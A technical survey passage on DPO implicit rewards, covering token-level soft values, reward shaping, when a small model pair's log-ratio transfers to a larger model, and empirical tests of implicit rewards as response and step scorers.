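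Cohen and colleagues use telescoping to compute soft values from two language models. They estimate the prompt's soft value once by sampling from the reference model, then add beta times the log-ratio of each token. The running total is the tuned model's implied soft value at each point in the response. They prove that these totals satisfy the soft Bellman equation for any model in training, even a bad one, because next-token probabilities sum to one. The total can be checked against something outside the model only at the last token, where it should equal the actual reward. If it does for every response, all the intermediate values are correct too.

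The token-level reading therefore needs no assumptions beyond those of the response-level one. It is also no more reliable, because both describe only the reward that the checkpoint implies. Cohen and colleagues built a training method on the final comparison alone, without a separate network to estimate values. Models trained with it solved a larger share of competitive programming problems within ten attempts than models trained with PPO.

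Some decoding methods search for the partial response that maximizes the sum of the rewards so far, beta times the reference log-probability, and the estimated soft value of what comes next. Rafailov and colleagues note that this sum telescopes to beta times the tuned model's log-probability plus a constant for the prompt, so searching for the most probable text under the tuned model should find the same responses. They tried this with beam search, which keeps several of the most probable partial responses at each step, using DPO-tuned versions of Pythia 2.8B to summarize Reddit posts. On 256 test prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge, five beams improved the win rate against the dataset's preferred summaries by 10–15%. With more beams, the search also found more of the learned reward's flaws, and the summaries became much longer and won less often.

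### Many per-token rewards, one tuned model

If the scorer gave a reward at every token, the action value $Q(s,v)$ would be the token's own reward $r(s,v)$ plus the soft value $V(s')$ of the next prefix. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, in the tree of prefixes, such per-token rewards correspond one to one with optimal action values. The rewards are easy to recover from the action values, because the soft Bellman equation gives the soft value of every prefix, and subtracting $V(s')$ from $Q(s,v)$ leaves $r(s,v)$.

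For the other direction, suppose two different rewards had the same optimal action values. Working back from the ends of the branches, we reach a token where the rewards differ although all later rewards agree. The soft values after that token then agree too, so the two action values at that token differ by the difference in reward, which contradicts the assumption. This argument requires a process that never returns to an earlier state. Earlier results for general decision processes relied on a discount factor below one, which language-model tuning does not normally use.

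Their action values include the term $\beta \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(v \mid s)$, so a model's raw logits can serve as $Q$. Then $Q - V$ is $\beta \log \pi^*$, and the reference term has to be subtracted separately to get $\beta$ times the log-ratio. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (Nguyen, Liu et al., 2026) omits the term, as the definition above does, so $Q - V$ is already $\beta$ times the log-ratio.

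The one-to-one correspondence does not extend to the action values, because probabilities do not determine them. Adding a constant $c(s)$ to every logit at a prefix $s$ raises $V(s)$ by $c(s)$ but changes no probability. The reward that fits the new action values is $r(s,v) + c(s) - c(s')$, so every choice of constants gives a per-token reward with the same optimal model.

This is potential shaping, which Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) analysed in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. Choose any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and change the reward to

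$$r'(s,v) = r(s,v) + \Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

They proved that this kind of added reward never changes the optimal policy, and that no other kind guarantees this in general. In text, if $\Phi$ is zero at finished responses, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the total reward of every response to $x$ changes by $-\Phi(x)$. Rafailov and colleagues add that this change cancels in Bradley–Terry comparisons, as $Z(x)$ does in DPO.

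Using the soft value as the potential turns the original reward into the advantage. In the shirt example, the original per-token rewards are 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1, and the shaped ones are 0, 0.493, 0.073, 0, 0.022 and 0. Tuning on either list would produce the same model. With the shaped rewards, the reference model's average of $e^{r'/\beta}$ over next tokens is always one, so all the soft values are zero and the best choice at each step depends only on the immediate shaped reward.

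Robotics researchers have used the same construction to learn from demonstrations. *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning* (Watson, Huang and Heess, 2023) first trains a policy to copy the demonstrator, then uses the scaled log-ratio of that copy to a prior as a reward for improving the policy through further practice. The reward is called "coherent" because the copy is already optimal for it. The construction requires the copy to match the prior wherever there are no demonstrations, so that unfamiliar actions get a log-ratio of zero. *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards* (2026) applies the method to large robot models.

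Nguyen and colleagues point out that a score for the finished response does not determine how to divide the reward among its tokens. Comparing the tuned and reference checkpoints gives one possible division, which credits each token with the change it makes in the soft value, but it cannot show which tokens the scorer rewarded.

### Token credit in practice

Rafailov and colleagues tested whether a trained model's per-token log-ratios assign credit sensibly. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the $38,000 salary to $250,000 and the entry-level position to a management one. DPO had trained the model only on judgements of whole summaries, yet its log-ratios changed clearly at the wrong salary and position and barely changed elsewhere. An advantage should behave this way, because the soft value has already fallen once the first error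 is in the prefix, and the correct tokens that follow lose nothing further. The evidence is limited to a few edited summaries compared by eye. Other researchers have used sums of per-token log-ratios to score partial answers, as Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) did in *TreeBoN* to drop weak responses early.

Log-ratios with the same form can fail badly when they do not come from tuning. Nguyen and colleagues ran one model on the same text with two prompts, one containing a helpful explanation and the other a plausible but wrong one, and scored each token by the difference in its log-probability. They used gpt-oss-20b on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. A response's average score separated correct from incorrect answers about as well as chance (AUC 0.505). Five training methods that used such scores reached 24.2–33.9% accuracy, compared with 64.2% for training on outcomes alone.

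The result was better for Qwen3-8B on biology questions, with the correct answer as the extra information. The AUC was 0.813–0.924, and training on the scores improved accuracy on held-out questions by 26.8–28.0%. These pairs differ in their prompts, not their training, so the earlier failure does not refute the advantage reading for a tuned model and its reference. It does suggest checking any pair's token scores against outcomes before treating them as credit.

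### The reference model's abilities

The soft value is an average over what the reference model would write next. In *Entropy-Regularized Process Reward Model*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) estimate this average from samples. They sample 15 step-by-step solutions to each mathematics problem, have a model complete the solution 16 times from each step, and put the results into the soft-value formula with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They point out that the value of a state in ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the policy still in training, whereas the soft value can be estimated from the reference model's samples before any tuning. The labels therefore measure a step's prospects when the model that generated the completions continues from it. Zhang and colleagues collected one set of labels with a Mistral model and another with a DeepSeek model.

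The same dependence applies to every token's log-ratio. Consider the division sign again, but with a larger reference model that usually notices a wrong start and corrects it. Suppose it also writes the sign 20% of the time, finishes correctly 98% of the time after it, and succeeds 90% of the time after any other token. Its overall chance of success from that prefix is 91.6%, and the log-ratio of the division sign is 0.06, compared with 0.99 for the small model, even though the prefix, token, scorer and beta are the same. Optimal tuning of the larger model would raise the sign's probability from 0.20 to 0.21, while adding the small pair's log-ratio at that step would raise it to 0.54.

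Here the two models agree on the direction, but the sign of the log-ratio can also flip. Suppose a response could instead begin by setting up an equation, and the small model is bad at algebra, so its chance of success falls from 20% to 5%. The log-ratio of that opening is −0.55, and tuning teaches the small model to avoid it. A larger model that finishes 98% of its equations correctly and succeeds 91.6% of the time overall would have a log-ratio of +0.06 for the same opening. The small pair's log-ratio is therefore correct for the small model but would wrongly discourage the larger one from using this opening.

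Part of each token's log-ratio is therefore a forecast about the reference model. For the end marker, the action value is just the reward, so the model's abilities affect only the soft value subtracted from it. Earlier in the response, both terms are forecasts. Beta times the small pair's log-ratio is still a valid per-token reward for the larger model, with the same optimum as the original reward. But the shaping potential that makes every soft value zero for the small model generally does not do so for the larger one. The larger model would have to look ahead, which adding log-ratios token by token does not do, so the result can differ from sequence-level reweighting even for two-token responses.

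## When adding a small pair's ratio equals tuning the large model

In the division-sign example, the small and large models had the same scorer and the same beta, yet adding the small pair's log-ratio moved the large model much too far. The error came from applying the ratio one token at a time. Applying it to whole responses would have given exactly the same result as tuning the large model.

### Whole responses

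Write $\pi_S$ and $\pi_L$ for the small and large reference models, and add a star for the model that tuning produces from each. If the small tuned model is the optimum for a reward $r$ with weight $\beta$, the formula for the optimum rearranges to

$$e^{r(x,y)/\beta} = Z_S(x)\, \frac{\pi_S^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

Suppose that tuning would take the large model to the optimum for the same reward and the same beta. Its formula contains the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$, so the small pair's expression can replace it:

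$$\pi_L^*(y \mid x) = \frac{Z_S(x)}{Z_L(x)}\; \pi_L(y \mid x)\, \frac{\pi_S^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_S(y \mid x)}$$

This is sequence-level reweighting. The fraction in front depends only on the prompt, so normalizing once over all responses gives its value without using the reward, beta or either $Z$. For the earlier prompt with three possible responses, the larger model's probabilities become 0.088, 0.718 and 0.194, the same as if that model were tuned directly on the reward.

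The assumptions can be relaxed a little. The two rewards may differ by any function of the prompt alone, because normalization removes it. If the small model's tuning used a beta of 0.1 and the large model's would use 0.05, squaring the small pair's ratio corrects for the difference. Neither run has to reach its optimum, as long as the two pairs' log-ratios differ only by a constant for each prompt. That condition is also necessary, because normalization doesn't remove any other difference between the log-ratios.

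The result depends on the KL penalty. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) works out how a reward and its tuned model determine each other under a wider family of penalties, which average a convex function of the ratio between the two models. If the penalty is the KL divergence with the two models swapped, the reward is a constant minus $\beta$ times the reciprocal of the ratio. To carry a shift from the small model to the large one, we would have to add a constant to the reciprocals of the small pair's ratios. Multiplying the large model by the small pair's ratio would give the wrong model.

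Without a KL penalty, the tuned model puts all its probability on the best response, so the ratio doesn't reflect how the others compare. Shi and colleagues give an example with two rewards and four responses. Each tuned model always gives the response its own reward scores highest, and the best compromise is one of the two remaining responses. Swapping the rewards of those two changes which one is the best compromise but leaves both tuned models unchanged, so no method of combining the models can always find it. We therefore cannot use the substitution above to determine which reward a small pair's ratio would carry to a larger model if the pair was tuned without a KL penalty.

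### One token at a time

Normalizing over all responses is as impractical as computing $Z(x)$, so token-by-token addition normalizes over the vocabulary at each step instead. At a prefix $s$, it multiplies the large reference model's probability of each next token by the small pair's ratio for that token, which is $e^{(Q_S(s,v) - V_S(s))/\beta}$. The soft value $V_S(s)$ is the same for every token and drops out in the normalization:

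$$\pi_{\mathrm{add}}(v \mid s) \propto \pi_L(v \mid s)\, e^{Q_S(s,v)/\beta}$$

The tuned large model follows the same formula with its own action values:

$$\pi_L^*(v \mid s) \propto \pi_L(v \mid s)\, e^{Q_L(s,v)/\beta}$$

These two distributions are identical if and only if $Q_L(s,v) - Q_S(s,v)$ is the same number for every next token $v$. When the response continues after $v$, the action value is the soft value of the longer prefix $s'$, which measures how well the reference model tends to finish from there. The condition is then

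$$V_L(s') - V_S(s') = c(s) \quad \text{for every next token } v$$

The difference $c(s)$ can vary between prefixes, but it must be the same for every token at a given prefix. Addition reproduces the tuned large model exactly only if this holds at every prefix the large model can reach.

A large model can therefore be much better than the small one without causing any error, as long as its advantage is the same whichever token comes next. Error arises when the advantage depends on the token, for example when one token leads to algebra, where the large model is far better, and another leads to guessing and checking, where it is only slightly better.

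The end marker makes the condition stricter. Its action value is the reward for stopping, which is the same for both models, so the difference for this token is zero. Because a softmax gives the end marker some probability at every prefix, the two models' soft values must, strictly, be equal after every other token too. This hardly matters in the middle of a sentence, where the marker's probability is tiny, but it matters where stopping and continuing are both plausible. Suppose stopping now gives an exponentiated reward of 2, while continuing gives an average of 1 with the small reference model and 4 with the large one, because the large one corrects its own mistakes. The small pair's ratio doubles the odds of stopping, while tuning the large model would halve them.

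The condition does hold in some useful cases:

- **One-token outputs.** If the response is a single letter in a multiple-choice test, each action value is just the reward for that letter. Nothing comes later for the models to do differently.
- **The last token of a longer response.** If the format fixes where the response ends, the final choice has the same property. The earlier tokens are already in the prefix, and both models earn the same reward from there.
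- **Tokens that do not affect what the rest will earn.** If a solution could begin with "So" or "Thus" and neither model does better after one than after the other, the difference in soft value is the same for both words.

The condition also holds if the two models would complete every longer prefix equally well, even if their next-token probabilities differ.

### A counterexample with two tokens

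Suppose every response consists of two tokens, each A or B. The exponentiated reward $e^{r/\beta}$ is 4 for AA and 1 for the other three responses. Both reference models choose A first with probability 0.5. After an A, the small model writes A again with probability 0.5 and the large model with probability 0.9. Their probabilities after a B don't matter, because both responses that start with B have the same reward.

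For the small model, the average exponentiated reward is $0.5 \times 4 + 0.5 \times 1 = 2.5$ after an A and 1 after a B. At the prompt it is the average of these two, 1.75. Tuning therefore raises the probability of a first A to $0.5 \times 2.5 / 1.75$, or 0.714. For the large model, the average after an A is $0.9 \times 4 + 0.1 \times 1 = 3.7$, and at the prompt it is 2.35. Tuning the large model would raise the probability of a first A to $0.5 \times 3.7 / 2.35$, or 0.787.

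| Probability of | Small reference | Small tuned | Large reference | Large, tuned exactly | Large, after addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A as first token | 0.500 | 0.714 | 0.500 | 0.787 | 0.714 |
| A as second token, after A | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.900 | 0.973 | 0.973 |
| AA | 0.250 | 0.571 | 0.450 | 0.766 | 0.695 |

Addition gets the second token right, because it is the last one, but the first token wrong. The two reference models assign the same probabilities to the first token, so addition gives the large model the same probability as the small tuned model, 0.714. The small model's ratio for a first A reflects its even chance of finishing with another A. The large model finishes with an A nine times out of ten, so a first A is worth more under the large model than the ratio indicates.

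Addition does only slightly worse than exact tuning here. In units of beta, the large reference model scores 0.624 on the KL-regularized objective, addition scores 0.840 and exact tuning scores 0.854, so addition achieves 94% of the possible improvement. But the errors compound over longer responses. If a response consists of ten such pairs of tokens, each with its own reward, the exactly tuned model writes AA all ten times with probability 0.070, compared with 0.026 for addition.

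We can check that the fault lies in the second step and not the first by changing the large model. Suppose it chooses A first with probability 0.8, unlike the small model, but then chooses A again with probability 0.5, as the small model does. Exact tuning and addition then both give A a probability of 0.909 as the first token.

The size of the error can also be read off the normalizing sums. At each prefix, addition divides by

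$$N(s) = \sum_v \pi_L(v \mid s)\, \frac{\pi_S^*(v \mid s)}{\pi_S(v \mid s)}$$

Sequence-level reweighting does not divide by these sums, so the probability it gives a response equals the token-by-token probability times the product of $N(s)$ over the response's prefixes, up to a constant factor that depends only on the prompt. In the example, $N$ is 1 at the prompt, 1.48 after an A and 1 after a B. Weighting each sampled response that starts with A by 1.48, and every other response by 1, raises the probability of AA from 0.695 back to 0.766.

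Computing these sums takes no extra passes through the models, but it requires log-probabilities rather than logits, because subtracting logits leaves constants that would make the product wrong.

### Published guarantees

The counterexample contradicts the derivation of the addition formula in the appendix of *On Giant's Shoulders* (Fan, Lu and colleagues, 2024), a paper that adjusts the strength of the addition at each step. The derivation repeats the DPO algebra and substitutes the small model's implicit reward into the formula for the large model's optimum, which gives sequence-level reweighting. It then moves to logits "by taking the logarithms". But the logarithm of a whole response's probability is a sum over its tokens, and normalizing separately at each token need not give the same distribution. In the two-token example, the derivation's premises all hold, and its conclusion gives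 AA a probability of 0.695 instead of 0.766. The substitution also assumes, without argument, that tuning the large model would follow the small model's reward.

Fan and colleagues choose the strength $\alpha$ by also assuming that tuning shifts a small and a large model by the same KL divergence at each step, which a shared reward does not imply. In the two-token example, exact tuning shifts the first-token distribution by 0.176 in the large model and 0.095 in the small one. At the second token after an A, the shifts are 0.040 in the large model and 0.193 in the small one. Matching the small model's shift there would push $\alpha$ to the top of its usual range of 0 to 2, giving the second A a probability of 0.993, compared with 0.973 under exact tuning.

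A bound by Shi and colleagues comes closer to a guarantee, though for a different problem. They tune a copy of one reference model for each of several rewards, then combine the copies to serve a weighted mix of the rewards. On whole responses, the right combination is the product of the copies' probabilities, each raised to the power of its weight. The copies are not exact optima, so they assume that each one's log-probability is within $L$ of the optimum's for every response. They also assume that the KL divergence of the reference model from each copy, and from each optimum, is at most $C$. The combined model then falls short of the best possible objective by at most $2e^{C}L$, in units of beta.

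The theorem does not cover a small pair applied to a large model, because it requires a shared reference and non-negative weights that sum to one. Token-by-token addition involves two different reference models and gives the small one a weight of −1. The proof relies on a weighted product of probabilities never being larger than their weighted average, which fails with a negative weight. The paper's appendix treats the small pair separately, assuming that tuning implicitly optimizes some reward and writing the product of the large model and the small pair's ratio as the tuned large model. This is the exactness result for whole responses, with the shared reward and beta left implicit.

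The theorem also concerns whole-response probabilities, while the method picks one token at a time. Shi and colleagues list this among their limitations, and a shared reference does not remove the problem. Suppose two copies of the small reference model from the counterexample, which chooses every token with probability 0.5, are tuned for different rewards. One reward favours AA and the other favours AB, each with an exponentiated reward of 4 for the favoured response and 1 for every other. Each copy begins with A 71.4% of the time, so an equal mix of their logits does too. The optimum for the average of the two rewards begins with A only 66.7% of the time. The mix overshoots because each copy's first-token probabilities are set as if the response can go on to earn that copy's full reward, and no response can earn both.

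A simpler bound of this kind holds for a small pair with sequence-level reweighting. Let $g(y)$ be the small pair's log-ratio for a response $y$ minus the log-ratio that exact tuning would give the large model. The reweighted distribution is then the exactly tuned large model's distribution multiplied by $e^{g(y)}$ and normalized. The log-ratio of the reweighted model to the tuned one is $g(y)$ minus the log of the average of $e^{g}$ under the tuned model. That log-average lies between the smallest and largest values of $g$. The KL divergence from the optimum, and so the shortfall in the objective in units of beta, is therefore at most the largest value of $g$ minus the smallest.

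If the two sizes share a reward and beta, and each of the small tuned model's log-probabilities is within $L$ of its optimal value, then the range of $g$ is at most $2L$. By the same reasoning, the factor $e^C$ in the several-reward theorem is unnecessary. When $C = 5$, this factor makes the published bound 148 times looser than it needs to be.

Even the tighter bound gives little assurance for long responses. Log-probability errors can add up over tokens, so an error of 0.01 per token could reach 5 over 500 tokens. $L$ also has to cover every possible response, including text the small model never wrote during training, where nothing in the training keeps the error small.

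*W2S-AlignTree* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searches over the large model's possible responses and scores them with a small pair's log-ratio. To justify using a small pair, the paper assumes that the small tuned model's probability of each response is proportional to the large tuned model's probability raised to some positive power $\alpha$, and that the two reference models are related in the same way with the same $\alpha$. For a given prompt, the small pair's log-ratio then equals $\alpha$ times the large pair's plus a constant, so both rank the responses in the same order.

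The conclusion follows, but the assumptions are nearly equivalent to it. The assumption about the reference models implies that, before tuning, both models rank all responses in the same order and one is just a flatter version of the other. This conflicts with the usual reason for wanting a large model. In the example about the capital of France, the small reference model's logits for "Paris", "the" and "Lyon" were 2, 1 and 0, and the large model's were 5, 1 and 0. Matching the gap between the first two tokens requires an $\alpha$ of 0.25, while matching the gap between the last two requires an $\alpha$ of 1. If the large model knows something that the small one does not, usually no single power will fit.

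The two assumptions also conflict with a shared beta. If the small reference is a flattened version of the large one, and tuning applies the same factor $e^{r/\beta}$ to both, the small pair has the large pair's log-ratio at full strength, not multiplied by $\alpha$. Both assumptions can hold only if $\alpha$ is 1 or the small model was tuned with a beta $1/\alpha$ times as large.

Ding and colleagues add an error term to allow for deviations and note that the ranking is preserved if this term stays small or stable across the candidates, but they do not bound it. Two responses keep their order as long as their error terms differ by less than $\alpha$ times the difference in their rewards. This condition covers only finished responses, but the search also scores unfinished ones, and a small pair can rank two prefixes in the wrong order for the large model, as in the earlier example of opening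 with an equation.

Chakraborty, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *Transfer Q*, use similar algebra to move between rewards at a single size. They have a baseline model tuned for one reward $r_{\mathrm{BL}}$ and want the model tuned for another reward $r$, from the same reference and with the same beta. Dividing one optimum by the other cancels the reference model:

$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{BL}}(y \mid x)\, e^{(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{BL}}(x,y))/\beta}$$

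This indirect transfer is exact for whole responses. The reference model cancels only because both optima share it. If the models differed in size, the ratio of the large reference to the small one would remain, and that ratio contains all the large model's additional knowledge. The method also needs the target reward as an explicit function, which a small pair's checkpoints do not provide.

The theorem covers only the simpler case where the baseline model already has the target reward. It bounds how much less reward the method earns than a model that maximizes reward with no penalty. The main term in the bound is beta times the KL divergence of that reward-maximizing model from the reference. If one response is best, this divergence is the negative log-probability of that response under the reference model. For a 500-token response with a probability of one half per token, the divergence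 is about 347, so with a beta of 0.1 the term is about 35. That bound is uninformative if rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the gap then can't exceed 1. The theorem is also not about reaching the KL-regularized optimum. The method applies an estimate of the reward to a model already tuned for that reward, so it deliberately goes further than exact tuning would.

*COLLAB*, a follow-up by Chakraborty, Bhatt and colleagues (2025), switches between several tuned models during a response. Its bound on the lost reward includes a mismatch term, the largest absolute difference between the target reward and the reward of the best-matching model. A guarantee for size transfer would need such a term, but this one is too sensitive, because adding 100 to one of the rewards increases the bound by about 100 without changing either tuned model. The spread of the difference across responses to one prompt,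 used in the bound on $g$ above, avoids this problem. The paper calls the rewards behind existing models latent and unobservable, so in practice nobody could compute its mismatch term from the models alone.

### Three errors that experiments must separate

Write $\Delta_S(y)$ and $\Delta_L(y)$ for the small and large pairs' log-ratios on a whole response. The difference between directly tuning the large model and adding the small pair's ratio splits exactly into two parts:

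$$\log \pi_L^*(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{add}}(y \mid x) = \left[\Delta_L(y) - \Delta_S(y)\right] + \sum_t \log N(s_t)$$

For AA in the counterexample, the bracket is −0.295 and the sum is 0.392. Together they give 0.097, the log of 0.766/0.695. The bracket is the same for all four responses, so it is one of the harmless per-prompt constants. The error comes entirely from the sum, which is 0.392 for responses that start with A and 0 for the rest.

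*Local-normalization error* is the gap between adding the small pair's log-ratio token by token and reweighting whole responses by it. It comes from the per-token normalizers $N(s_t)$. If $\sum_t \log N(s_t)$ is the same for all responses to a prompt, the error is zero, and the more the sum varies, the larger the error can be. Measuring it requires the large reference model and the small pair, but no tuned large model. The error can occur even when the two sizes share a reward perfectly, so a disappointing result from adding logits does not show that the reward failed to transfer.

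*Reward mismatch* is the difference between the reward implied by tuning the small model and the one implied by tuning the large model in the same way. It appears in the bracket as variation in $\Delta_L(y) - \Delta_S(y)$ across responses to the same prompt, and better normalization cannot remove it. Supervised tuning of both models on the same demonstrations produces it even when training works perfectly. Reinforcement learning with the same scorer can also produce it, for example if one run stops closer to its optimum than the other. Measuring it requires tuning the large model, or at least a model of intermediate size.

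*Off-distribution error* is the part of the bracket that comes from text the small models would rarely write. A large model will write some of that text, such as a proof by a method the small models never try. The small pair still assigns the proof a log-ratio, which might be accurate, close to zero or badly wrong.

Reward mismatch and off-distribution error both make the two pairs' log-ratios disagree, so averaging the disagreement over responses doesn't distinguish them. If the disagreement is concentrated on text that the small reference model gives low probability, off-distribution error is the more likely cause. If it is just as large on text that both models commonly generate, the small and large tuned models have learned different rewards.

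## Tests of the log-ratio as a scorer of responses

A small pair's log-ratio is worth applying to a larger model only if it is a good reward. Researchers usually test this by taking two responses to the same prompt, one judged better by a person or a stronger model, and counting how often the better one has the higher log-ratio. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The unknown constant for the prompt cancels in each comparison and beta changes only the scale, so the test needs only the two checkpoints and some labelled pairs.

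### Preferences from other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared the implicit reward from a DPO model with an explicit reward model, which outputs a score through a linear layer on its hidden state. They trained both on the same preferences, starting from Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B and Mistral 7B.

In three of their five settings, they trained on one preference dataset (HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena or UltraFeedback) and tested on the other two and three more datasets. The other two settings each changed one thing. One kept UltraFeedback's prompts but used new responses from Llama 3 models, and the other trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles.

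On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model won 52% of the comparisons, about what we would expect from two equally accurate scorers. On unfamiliar datasets it won more than 90%, and the implicit reward's accuracy was lower by 3 percentage points on average and by 7 at most. Both scorers lost much more accuracy than that from the change of dataset. For Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback, the explicit model fell from 77.5% to 65.6% and the implicit reward from 74.8% to 62.0%. Averaged over the three training datasets, the implicit reward trailed on unfamiliar data by 3.7 points for Gemma 2B, 1.4 for Gemma 7B and 3.2 for Mistral 7B, so model size alone does not explain the gap.

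The explicit model did not always score higher. When Lin and colleagues trained Gemma 2B on Chatbot Arena, the implicit reward scored about a point higher on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. It also scored higher on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, with 60.1% against 56.3%. With the other two training datasets, the explicit model led on RewardBench by 6 to 7 points.

They also used both scorers to label data for further training. In each round, Gemma 2B wrote eight responses to each prompt, the scorer picked the best and the worst, and DPO trained the model on that pair. An automatic judge then compared the model's answers with GPT-4's, with a correction for length. The first DPO model won 10.1% of the time. After two more rounds, the win rate was 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and 11.1% with the implicit reward's. The scorer that ranked responses more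 accurately therefore also produced the better model, though this is only one small model on one benchmark.

### Sensitivity to wording

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* examines the cause of this gap. The paper analyzes how a single gradient step on a preference pair changes the score of a new response, with the hidden representations held fixed. For an explicit reward model, the score rises if the new response's hidden state is closer to that of the preferred response than to that of the rejected one. Hidden states reflect meaning, so a paraphrase of the preferred response usually gains too. For the log-ratio, the change also depends on whether the new response contains the same tokens, because raising the probability of one word lowers that of others that could fill the same place.

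Suppose that after an opening that signals agreement, the reference model writes "agree" with probability 0.5 and "concur" with probability 0.2. After an opening that signals disagreement, it writes "disagree" with probability 0.5 and "dissent" with probability 0.2. Training that rewards agreement raises the logit of "agree" by 1 and lowers the logit of "disagree" by 1. The probability of "concur" then drops to 0.108, a log-ratio of −0.62, while the probability of "dissent" rises to 0.292, a log-ratio of 0.38. The log-ratio is therefore higher for "dissent" than for "concur", even though the training rewarded agreement.

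In one controlled experiment, the prompts presented a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The researchers wrote four agreeing responses, which they marked as preferred, and four disagreeing ones, then trained explicit reward models and implicit rewards from four models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. Both kinds of scorer ranked the original responses perfectly. On paraphrases, the explicit models were still right every time, but the implicit rewards were right about 2% of the time, because the log-ratio ranked almost every pair in reverse.

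The effect was smaller with real preference data. The researchers trained scorers from six instruction-tuned models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, either on UltraFeedback (general chat) or on RewardMATH (correct and incorrect mathematics solutions). The table gives average accuracy in percent.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit reward model | Implicit reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Held-out pairs | 75.2 | 64.6 |
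| UltraFeedback | The same pairs, paraphrased or translated into French or Spanish | 66.5 | 60.2 |
| UltraFeedback | Mathematics and code | 62.1 | 72.0 |
| RewardMATH | Held-out pairs | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| RewardMATH | Mathematics from RewardBench | 98.8 | 51.5 |
| RewardMATH | Chat and code | 50.5 | 51.7 |

In the fifth row, the implicit reward ranked mathematics solutions almost perfectly in one dataset and was close to guessing on solutions from another. In the third row, the implicit reward trained on chat did 10 points better than the explicit one on mathematics and code. The paper does not explain why. This result also conflicts with Lin and colleagues' results, in which Gemma 2B trained on UltraFeedback scored 71.7% on RewardBench's reasoning questions with the implicit reward and 83.0% with the explicit one. The claim that implicit rewards generalize worse is therefore well supported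 for changes in wording but not for changes in subject.

The researchers tested two other possible causes of the gap. They let an explicit model use the hidden states of intermediate tokens, as a log-ratio does, and they removed the reference model from an implicit reward. The gap persisted in both cases.

A larger model's response may have the same content as a small model's but different wording. If the small pair's log-ratio depends on wording, it can penalize a good response because the small models would have phrased it differently.

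### Recognizing answers the model cannot write

Another possible cause of the gap is that a DPO model has to learn to write good responses as well as recognize them, and writing is often harder. The same paper tested this with Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a graph that visit every vertex once and return to the start. Checking whether a route is a Hamiltonian cycle is easy, but finding one is hard in general. Each prompt described a graph with 10 vertices. The preferred response listed the vertices in an order that forms a cycle, and the rejected response listed them in an order that does not.

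The researchers trained Pythia 1B on 1,000 such examples and tested on 200 new ones. The implicit reward reached an accuracy of 0.993 and the explicit reward model 0.980. Yet the tuned model used to compute the implicit reward did not write a correct cycle for any graph in the training or test set.

The log-ratio can rank responses perfectly even when the tuned model rarely produces a correct one, because it measures a change in probability. Suppose the reference model orders 10 vertices at random and the graph has only one cycle. The cycle can be written in 20 ways, depending on the starting vertex and the direction, out of about 3.6 million orderings, so the reference model succeeds with probability $5.5 \times 10^{-6}$. Tuning could give every correct ordering a log-ratio 5 higher than every incorrect one, which would rank all pairs perfectly. The tuned model would then succeed about 148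 times as often, but still only once in about 1,200 attempts. The paper proves more generally that a perfect ranking with a margin of $\delta$ in reward requires the probability of a correct answer to grow by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$.

The need to generate responses therefore does not explain the lower ranking accuracy. Swamy and colleagues' explanation, that checking an answer can be simpler than producing one, may still apply to differences between the trained language models.

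### Scoring the steps of a solution

A process reward model scores each step of a solution, which helps to locate where the reasoning goes wrong. Training one normally requires a label for every step. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards Without Process Labels*, showed that a log-ratio trained only with labels for whole responses can also score steps. The running total of beta times the token log-ratios gives the prefix's soft value under the learned reward, as in Cohen and colleagues' use of telescoping, and a step's score is the change in this total over that step. The step scores are therefore consistent with the learned reward, even if that reward is wrong.

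To test the scores, Yuan and colleagues sampled eight solutions from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct for each of 33,000 mathematics problems and marked them by their final answers. They then trained the same model as a scorer with four losses, including DPO and cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifying answers as right or wrong. They evaluated the scorers by best-of-N selection on 500 problems from the MATH benchmark. In this method, a generator writes N solutions, the scorer rates each by its worst step, and the highest-rated solution counts as the answer. The 8-billion-parameter scorer rated solutions from generators with 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

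Averaged over the three generators and N of 4, 16 and 64, the DPO scorer reached 50.4% and the cross-entropy version reached 48.4%. A scorer trained on step labels from Math-Shepherd, which estimates each step's quality by sampling completions from it, reached 47.8%, and the Math-Shepherd approach took about 39 times as much computation.

These results are good for a scorer that takes few resources, but they are weaker evidence for the log-ratio than they seem. Yuan and colleagues also ran the test with the log-probability under the untrained reference model, and with the DPO model's log-probability without subtracting the reference model's. The table shows the percentage of problems solved with 64 solutions per problem.

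| Scorer | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (one solution) | 9.6 | 44.6 | 63.2 |
| Reference model's log-probability | 18.4 | 52.2 | 71.0 |
| DPO model's log-ratio | 28.8 | 57.0 | 72.2 |
| DPO model's log-probability alone | 27.8 | 57.6 | 73.2 |

With the 70-billion-parameter generator, scoring responses by the log-ratio solved only six more problems out of 500 than scoring them by the untrained model's log-probability. Dropping the reference model from the log-ratio changed the results by at most one point in either direction. The test therefore cannot show that subtracting the reference model's log-probability matters, and the reference model could already provide most of the gain for the largest generator.

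The models that scored responses well also became worse at solving problems. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct directly solved 45.2% of the problems before training, 25.8% after DPO training, and 28.6% after cross-entropy training. Only KTO improved its solve rate, to 46.6%, but KTO had produced the worst scorer of the four losses.

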